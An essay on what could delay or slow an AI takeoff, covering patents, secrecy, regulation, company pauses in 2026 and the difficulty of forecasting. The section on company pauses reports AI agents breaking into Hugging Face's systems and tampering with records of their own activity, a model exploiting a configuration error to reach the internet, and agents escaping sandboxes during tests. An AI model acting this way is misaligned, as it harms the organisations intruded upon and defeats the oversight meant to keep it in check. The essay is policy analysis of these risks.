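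Almost none of the increase in innovation happened in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open up. AT&T's local telephone companies still refused to connect telephones that its own factory hadn't made, so free patents were of little use to rival manufacturers. The journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), likewise finds a lasting increase only in other industries. Patents are only one barrier to competition. If AI companies had to license all their patents, a small rival would still lack their chips, data and unpublished methods.

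A company can also buy a rival's invention to stop its development. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Ederer, Ma and Cunningham (2021) studied drug projects whose developers had been bought by another company. The new owner was less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with the owner's existing products, especially if those products had little competition or many years of patent protection left. The researchers conservatively estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted only to end the project. A disproportionate number of these purchases were just small enough to avoid review by competition authorities.

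Companies sometimes buy competitors to shut down their drug projects. According to Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions We Come to Bury Not Boost Innovation*, which draws on data from more than 35,000 drug projects over 21 years, about 5% more drugs would enter development each year without these purchases. That matters to patients who need those drugs, but a similar effect on AI would hardly change the timing of a takeoff. If AI progress were 5% slower, ten months of progress would take about 16 days longer.

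AI companies also have less reason to suppress a breakthrough than AT&T did. AT&T controlled the telephone network and could be fairly sure that no American competitor would use magnetic recording against it. An AI company that shelved a much better training method to protect its existing products would risk losing customers to a rival that found the same method a few months later. It might still keep the method off the market while using it internally, which would hide the progress without slowing it much.

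### Why AI companies prefer secrecy

Patents have not visibly stopped leading AI developers from using one another's basic ideas. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google obtained a US patent on it in 2019. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and Google isn't known to have sued any rival over it. One likely reason is that large technology companies each own thousands of patents, so a company that sues a rival can expect to be sued in return. This restraint is a business decision, and a company that fell behind its rivals might choose to sue.

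Secrecy has become a more important barrier. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the model's size, design, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy suits AI research because a company can sell access to a model while keeping the model and the methods behind it on its own computers, whereas a drug company's competitors can buy its pills and analyse them. To patent a training method, an AI company would have to publish it, and would then struggle to find out whether rivals were using it inside their own data centres.

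Secrecy slows a field by making companies repeat one another's work. Suppose four companies each find one improvement a month, and no two find the same one. After a year, each company has 48 improvements if they all publish, but only 12 if none do. The real difference is smaller, because companies often discover the same things and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. Still, widespread secrecy could delay the point at which any company's AI is good enough to take over its own development.

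After that point, the leading company would be making most of its discoveries itself, so secrecy would slow it less than before but would still slow everyone else. This weakens Hanson's argument that no project could get far ahead, which assumes that rivals could usually buy or copy a successful project's work. Secrecy could therefore delay a takeoff and leave one company further ahead once it began.

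### Inventions with no human inventor

US patent law also requires a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Guidance that the US patent office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have formed a definite idea of the complete invention. A researcher can meet this standard if she uses AI to work out the details of her own design, but she may not if she only tells an AI system to make training cheaper and it finds the method itself.

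As AI does more of the research by itself, companies may be able to patent fewer of the results. This would weaken the reward for inventing things, but it would also leave fewer new patents for others to work around. Companies would have another reason to keep their methods secret. They may also find ways to involve a person just enough to qualify for a patent, and patent examiners would find it difficult to check who had the idea.

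### How fast the law moves

The legal system is very slow compared with most of the takeoffs that people have proposed.

| Event | Usual or observed delay |
|---|---|
| US patent office publishes an application | 18 months after filing |
| Appeals court rules on a patent's validity | About 10 years after filing, on average |
| Later inventions increase once a patent falls | More than 2 years after the ruling |
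| Antitrust lawsuit opens AT&T's patents | 7 years after the lawsuit began |
| Patent expires | 20 years after filing |

In the worked example by Chan and colleagues, AI software becomes about 500 times as efficient in 17 months. If the company had applied for a patent on the first day, the patent office would publish the application a month after those 17 months ended. In an emergency, a judge can sometimes order a company within days to stop using an invention, but the patent's owner first has to find out about the use and persuade the judge. If a takeoff lasted 100 hours and happened inside a company's data centre, the owner would probably learn of it afterwards.

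Patents can also slow research without a lawsuit, because companies may avoid methods that could get them sued. Suppose this slowed AI progress by 30% at every stage, the top of Williams's range for the genome. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.43 times as long, so the 17 months would become 24, and a 100-hour takeoff would last just under six days. The delay would be useful but wouldn't prevent a runaway, because slowing every stage by the same percentage leaves the loop strength unchanged. To weaken the loop, patents would have to hold back a larger share of research as the technology advanced, perhaps because each new method needed licences from more owners than the last.

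Patents could have a larger effect on when a takeoff starts. While people still do most of the research, a dispute that stops a small company from using an important method for five years might delay the discoveries that depend on that method. But other companies would look for another method, and AI could help them find one, so the delay would probably be shorter than the dispute.

Patents would also matter more once a takeoff reached the physical world. A patent owner can buy a competitor's robot or medical device and take it apart to check for infringement, and the years needed to build factories would give courts time to act. Galasso and Schankerman found that the fields where patents block later work the most include electronics and medical instruments. A company whose AI had designed a much better surgical robot in an afternoon might spend years negotiating with the owners of the patents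 on its parts.

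## Regulation and voluntary pauses

Some restraints can delay the start of a takeoff but can't slow one that has begun. If a council refuses permission for a data centre, a company may have to wait longer for the chips it needs to automate its research, but it can still do what it likes with the chips it has. A slow official makes a takeoff slower if the company needs approval before each step, but not if the company may carry on until an official orders it to stop.

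### What the law requires

Almost all current law lets an AI company carry on until somebody stops it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But these powers mainly concern models on the market, and a takeoff would probably start with a model a company was using for its own research.

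New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the reporting rules in both states and in the EU's code of practice either cover research inside AI companies poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. A regulator might hear about an accident within days and still not know that a company's research had become ten times as fast.

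On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

Governments can move quickly when they already have the power to act. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest leading models, citing national security. The order did not limit the training of new models.

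### Chips, electricity and building permits

Developers also need permission to build data centres and connect them to the electricity grid, so withholding it could slow the growth of computing power. According to earlier sections, effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.2-fold. If better methods supplied the rest, they contributed a factor of about 2.4 a year. If computing power stopped growing and methods kept improving at that rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take roughly eight years instead of three.

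A real restriction would probably cause a shorter delay, because a company could build in another country, replace old chips with better ones, or move chips from serving customers to training. But algorithms might improve more slowly without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute.

Refusing permits would do little to slow a takeoff driven by better software on existing chips, which is the kind Forethought's report describes. To slow one, a government would need some control over data centres that are already running. Chan and colleagues suggest that data-centre operators and AI companies help prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, which could stop automated research without interrupting service to customers.

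### What the companies have paused

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Within months, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

| Company and date | What it paused or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | 2 weeks |
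| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end |
| Anthropic, from November | Main training run for its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new leading model to develop better AI | 14 days per model |

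OpenAI's August pause followed the discovery that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also stopped running its leading models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI soon resumed smaller training runs but kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research".

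The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its leading models offline, using stored copies of web pages. This restriction could outlast the pause, though it limits what the models can reach more than how fast they improve.

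Outsiders can't easily tell how well such repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

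The two OpenAI pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if the company had made no progress on those days, it would have lost less than a fifth of one doubling in software efficiency at the current pace.

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announcing that the company had moved the start of its next main training run from November to January. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights (the adjustable numbers a thief would need to copy it). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved staff to safety work, fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal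 systems, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

A training run that starts six weeks late may finish less than six weeks late. If training methods kept improving at the current pace, they would be about 24% more efficient by the new starting date. A run that would have taken 90 days could then reach the same ability in about 73 days, and would finish about 25 days late. The delay would be longer if moving researchers to safety work had slowed that improvement.

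### Why restraint is hard to keep up alone

A company that pauses bears the losses from the delay alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer takeoff. Its competitors can also use the time to catch up. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by pausing for six weeks.

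Companies also lose more by pausing during a takeoff. If progress became ten times as fast as today, a six-week pause would mean missing about 14 months of progress at today's pace. Each company would therefore lose the most by pausing when a pause would be most useful to everyone else. Anthropic's February policy has a similar weakness. If every company paused only when it had a large lead, and none had one, none would pause.

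OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, says the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that would gladly slow down with everyone else may therefore keep going because it can't tell what the others are doing.

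Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run start. The essay accepts that the delay is probably real, because in October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

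The 2026 pauses show that companies sometimes hold back despite competition. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. But the companies kept selling their existing products during all these delays, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. There is much less evidence about whether a company would stop if that meant losing most of its revenue or falling far behind.

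### Proposals for a common pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these principles would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, the government could block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before advancing further.

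The proposal most directly relevant to the length of a takeoff would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is a shorter version. In the earlier example of a company that splits every tenfold gain in efficiency between speed and ability, six training runs fit into about 100 hours and effective compute grows a thousandfold. With a waiting period, those six runs would take much longer if each depended on help from the previous model.

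| Waiting period | Time for the same six runs |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 days |
| 14 days | About 3 months |
| 60 days | About a year |
| 90 days | About 18 months |

The company could keep doing research with its older models while it waited, so the real delay might be shorter. Even so, the runaway that Ord describes depends on ever shorter rounds, and if no model could contribute to its successors for 14 days, every round would take at least 14 days. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not keep accelerating enough to produce a takeoff in hours.

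Anthropic's rule applies after the company trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, so its effect depends on what counts as a new model. If better instructions, new scaffolding or a day of fine-tuning don't count, the company could still use the fastest known kinds of improvement without waiting. The rule also exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

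Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Suppose a law allowed effective compute to double at most once a month. A thousandfold increase would then take at least ten months, however good AI became at research. This limit would still allow progress more than three times as fast as the tenfold yearly growth assumed above, so it would barely constrain companies until progress accelerated a great deal. The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic, because their staff helped write it in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

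A speed limit on AI progress needs an agreed way to measure that progress, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to guess among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI has started to publish its own progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it. OpenAI also wants companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold, and thinks the first of these tests should focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

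Perplexity would not reflect some of the fastest improvements. For example, the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games did not change its ability to predict text. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, a company could make a model far more capable by changing how it used the model. The other tests would have to detect this before the company moved on to the next improvement.

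Some critics think these proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks.

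Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making advanced AI safe will require many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that although Anthropic hopes to lead by example, its own efforts to build superintelligence encourage others to compete.

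Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the problem of choosing a safe speed, but the law would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a company to know when to stop. This is hard for the same reason it is hard to say when a takeoff ends.

### The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected new guardrails for AI in September 2026, saying the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

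Even people who want to slow AI down accept part of this case. Amodei, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A slowdown would also delay medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours.

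Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a product voluntarily. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, which could happen before a company released anything. KTVU also lists an incident in August in which Muse gained access to another company's systems during a security test, and an accident like that can happen even if a company holds the model back from customers.

Trump's argument is strongest if rival countries would not slow down too, since an American slowdown would then give up part of the lead without delaying the takeoff by much. It is weaker if the biggest danger is that whoever reaches the takeoff first loses control of the AI. His administration's order to Anthropic in June showed that the government was willing to restrict AI for national security reasons, which suggests that the disagreement is partly about which restraints are worthwhile.

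### Whether a pause makes the later rise steeper

A common objection to pauses is that factories keep making chips while AI research is stopped. When a company resumes research, it has an overhang of unused chips, so it progresses faster than it otherwise would have at that stage.

Suppose a takeoff would last two years with today's chips, its pace is proportional to the number of chips, and that number doubles every year. Without a pause, the growing supply of chips shortens the takeoff to about 15 months. The table compares this with the length of a takeoff that begins right after a one-year pause.

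| | Takeoff ends | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | After 15 months | 15 months |
| Research pauses, chips keep accumulating | After 21 months | 9 months |
| Research and chip growth both pause | After 27 months | 15 months |

The one-year pause in research makes the later rise steeper and delays the end by only six months. It doesn't bring the end forward, because the same chips would have arrived by the same dates without it. The delay is longer if research depends less on chips. If the pace of research rose only with the square root of the number of chips, the pause would delay the end by nearly eight months.

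Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on when people most need the time. The pause gives them a year to prepare, but they then have six months less to respond once the takeoff is under way. The year would probably matter more if they needed to finish security work or negotiate an agreement. The lost six months could matter more if nobody could study the worst problems until AI became much more capable. Also pausing the growth in chips avoids this exchange, but it requires governments or companies to restrain chip production or purchases in addition to research.

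The pauses of 2026 were far too short to create much of an overhang. If a company's chips double every year, it gains about 2% more in 11 days and about 8% more in six weeks. In a pause of several years, companies might stop buying chips they couldn't use for research, which would make the overhang grow more slowly than the calculation assumes. All of this also assumes that every company pauses. If only the leading company does, its nearest competitor may start the takeoff instead, with almost no delay and with chips it never stopped using.

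### How quickly people can respond

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 100-hour takeoff that began at the same time as the intrusion would have ended by 15 July, five days before OpenAI made the connection.

Other response times from 2026 vary widely, and legal deadlines start only when a company has discovered or identified what it must report.

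| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after spotting the September problem | Same day |
| Developer reports a serious incident under New York's law | Up to 72 hours |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the July intrusion | About a week |
| Developer reports a serious incident under California's law | Usually up to 15 days |
| Google discloses intrusions by its Gemini model during tests in May | About four months |

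The September response was much faster than the one in July, perhaps partly because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in between. A company might also notice a takeoff sooner than an intrusion, since its researchers would be watching the results of their own training runs. But important warnings can get lost among less important ones. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had behaved in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these caused no known harm in the outside world. Chan and colleagues also note that the agents in the July intrusion tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

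Legislatures are slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the takeoff lasts 17 months. If a legislature passed a law a year after the start, fewer than four of the nine doublings in software efficiency would have happened, and the law could still slow the rest. In a takeoff of days, a legislature would have no time to debate.

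Rules for a takeoff that lasts days therefore have to be in place before it starts and take effect without a new decision. A rule could require a company to stop automated research whenever progress passed a set limit, and to resume only after an evaluator approved the next step. The evaluator would already have to be inside the company, with access to its data and the authority to keep the research stopped. Fermi could shut down his reactor after 28 minutes because his team had built the control rods before starting the reaction.

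Someone would also have to choose the limit beforehand, without knowing what the early stages of a takeoff look like. If the limit were too low, ordinary research would trigger it so often that the company would have a strong reason to get it relaxed. If it were too high, or measured the wrong thing, the fastest part of the takeoff could be over before the research stopped.

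## Why the date and pace are hard to forecast

Anyone who writes a rule to stop a takeoff has to guess when it might start and how fast it might go. People who call the timing and speed unknowable could mean that no evidence would ever be enough to predict them, or only that today's evidence leaves a very wide range of possibilities. Better data could help a great deal in the second case but would be useless in the first.

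### Whether a takeoff is unknowable in principle

Vinge thought people's models of the world would stop working once minds greater than their own were driving events. Chess shows why this is plausible. Someone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well by making those moves. By the same reasoning, people can't work out in detail what a far more intelligent mind will invent or decide.

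The argument still allows some predictions after a takeoff. A weak chess player can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. Chips can't exchange signals faster than light, no matter who designs them. The argument applies even less to the start of a takeoff, because until then people do most of the research, and others can count their budgets and chips. The pace is harder to predict than the date, because it depends on what AI discovers once it has taken over the research.

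The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that new knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. To the extent that history depends on new knowledge, then, nobody can predict it scientifically. For example, someone who had predicted the transformer's design in 2010, in enough detail to build one, would have invented it seven years early. If a takeoff requires an idea that nobody has had yet, nobody can calculate its date by working out the idea in advance.

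But people can sometimes predict how fast a field will advance without knowing what it will discover. For decades, chip companies planned on chips continuing to improve, although nobody knew how engineers would design the later ones. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that a shortage will follow if a government sets a price too low. He also warned that a trend is not a law, and said that population growth, for example, could follow a trend for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

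Together, these two arguments mean that forecasters have to rely on trends that may not continue, though neither argument makes the start of a takeoff unknowable.

### How small errors become large ones

Even if the trend in AI research continued, a small error in measuring it could change the forecast completely. The last column of the table shows when efficiency would become infinite under the formula, assuming that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days and the loop strength stays constant. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, but the date is convenient for comparing forecasts.

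| Loop strength | First three doublings | First ten doublings | Mathematical end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 93 days | 352 days | Never |
| 1.05 | 87 days | 258 days | About 29 months |
| 1.2 | 79 days | 174 days | Under 8 months |

After three doublings, a loop at 1.05, which will run away, is only six days ahead of a loop at 0.95, which will fade. To tell them apart early, an observer would have to notice that the second doubling took 29 days instead of 31. Current measurements are far less precise than that. Published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, which implies that a doubling takes from under four months to more than twenty.

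The forecast is most sensitive to loop strength just above 1, where halving the distance to 1 roughly doubles the wait. It also depends on the length of the first doubling. If that took 4.5 months, about today's pace, the wait would be 11 years at a loop strength of 1.05 and just under three years at 1.2.

When AI is used to improve AI, progress could keep accelerating or the effect could fade, depending on the return to AI research. Published estimates of that return fall on both sides of the threshold between these outcomes. The strength of this feedback loop may also change over time, so a forecaster needs to know how it will change as well as what it is today.

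### Missing data and different models

AI companies could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing more. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, and little reliable data on the computing power used to train models since 2024. They particularly want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the companies, how the companies split research spending between people and computing, and how many technical advances come from AI.

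A company could easily check whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research by asking its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers would help almost as much as doubling both, chips are probably not a serious bottleneck yet. The managers could be wrong, but they know much more about their own projects than outsiders do.

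New data may not settle the argument. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described several models of automated research that could look similar for a long time. In one, AI takes over more and more tasks and progress explodes. In another, it takes over just as many, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating. In a third, a few tasks are hard to automate and limit the speed of everything else. In a fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so research goes very fast but still needs people.

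For example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as evidence of a deeper limit, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. The problem could therefore have taken a long time to solve, or a simple fix could soon have brought a large gain. The models' performance after that software improved would be better evidence if both groups predicted it beforehand.

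### A date read off a growth curve

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years:

world population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

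Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The formula gives about 1.9 billion people a century before the end and about 3.7 billion fifty years before it. At the end, the formula divides by zero, so the population becomes infinite.

The researchers attributed the accelerating population growth to a feedback loop. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can develop better technology, which lets it grow faster still. In AI forecasting terms, their curve has a loop strength of about 2.

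The date has now passed without incident, but the formula did well for decades. The table compares its mid-year values with the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), notes that von Foerster's formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993. Critics who called the paper absurd were right that its prediction would fail, but for thirty years the population figures seemed to support the formula.

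By then the feedback loop had long since weakened. Better medicine, hygiene and food production had allowed more children to survive. But as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, families then had fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the population grow faster. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Under von Foerster's formula, it would have reached that number at the beginning of 2009.

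Someone watching the population's growth rate would have noticed the slowdown more than a decade before someone watching only its size. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s or around 1970, depending on the estimate. By 1980, the formula required growth of about 2.1% a year and rising, while actual growth was already slowing.

The researchers gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin reflected how closely the old data fitted the curve, assuming that the formula was right and would remain so, and did not include the chance that people would start having fewer children. Even the old data fit a wider range of dates than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online essay with an interactive version of the formula, shows that a date around 2100 fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17.

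Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried again with data on population, world output and share prices. Their main estimate was 2052, give or take ten years, but it depended heavily on the formula. The simplest version gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for two American share indices. When they added waves that get shorter as the predicted date approaches, the best solution for population gave 2056 and another gave 2079. The ten-year margin came from repeating the calculation with a few data points added or removed. One of the eight versions, which left out all data after 1970, disagreed significantly with the others.

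Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed, and did not expect anything to become infinite. They argued that a singularity in the formula stands for an abrupt change to a new regime, which friction and physical limits smooth out. They saw the slowdown after 1970 as the start of that change, since the roughly 80 years from then to 2052 are only about 4% of two thousand years. This makes the theory hard to test, because if both faster and slower growth are consistent with an approaching singularity, nobody can tell from the date what to expect in 2052.

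Their share-price forecast was easier to test. One of their formulas implied that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. They warned readers to treat such extrapolations with great caution. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

Forecasters who extend AI trends face the same problem with much shorter records. A curve can fit past data well without showing whether the cause of the trend will last. Forecasters of AI research need to ask whether better software will keep making the next improvement easier to find, just as von Foerster needed to ask whether better technology would keep leading to larger families.

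### When a forecast changes the outcome

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek story, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy, and so helps fulfill it.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Von Foerster and his colleagues recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it has since fallen slightly below that. Their paper probably had little to do with the decline, though some people used the forecast in political arguments. Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) reports that a chemical industry witness cited the forecast to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to justify pesticides.

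The effect could be much stronger for AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. A forecast of an early takeoff could lead investors to pay for more chips, which might bring the takeoff forward. The same forecast could also lead companies or governments to slow down, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run.

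Public opposition can also affect the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A good forecast of AI therefore has to predict how people will react to AI, and perhaps to the forecast itself.

### How past forecasts have moved

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was well short of superhuman intelligence. He also gave a wider window of 2005 to 2030, which he still held to in 2010, and most of that window has now passed.

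Most other forecasts have moved earlier over the long run, with some reversals.

| Forecast | Latest value | How it has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 (July 2026) | Decades earlier since 2020, slightly later since 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (2023 survey) | 13 years earlier than in 2022 |
| AI Futures Project, automation of coding | Revised April 2026 | Later in 2025, then partly back |
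| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 2050 (spring 2026) | No comparable earlier date |

Volunteers on the website Metaculus make forecasts and update them as news comes in. In 2020 their typical forecast put general AI about half a century away. By late 2024 the forecast date was around 2031, and by July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, so the expected wait became only a little shorter over those twenty months or so.

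AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined forecast didn't reach an even chance until 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers didn't have a settled view.

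Late in 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the automation of coding a few years later than March 2027, the date in its *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier, as evidence grew that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. These reversals suggest that its next revision could easily move the dates by a year or more in either direction.

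The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more sceptical. Its typical expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists before 2100. If that happens, the typical date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of almost every mainly non-physical occupation. The Metaculus question is about a particular set of tests, so the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is partly due to different definitions of AGI. The institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

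All these forecasts concern dates. Far fewer forecasts cover the pace, and a forecaster can be right about when AI will match people but wrong by a factor of a hundred about the pace after that. In an August 2025 pilot study reported by Cunningham and colleagues, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The typical expert said 20% and the typical superforecaster said 8%.

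METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before makes those figures look somewhat low, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because it covers only one company, uses a different measure and falls short of a tripling. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. That could happen without the pace tripling if training runs or a shortage of chips still held research back.

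### What 25 researchers expected

People who build AI can see systems that the public can't, but their forecasts still differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over AI research, but their predictions diverged about what would happen after that.

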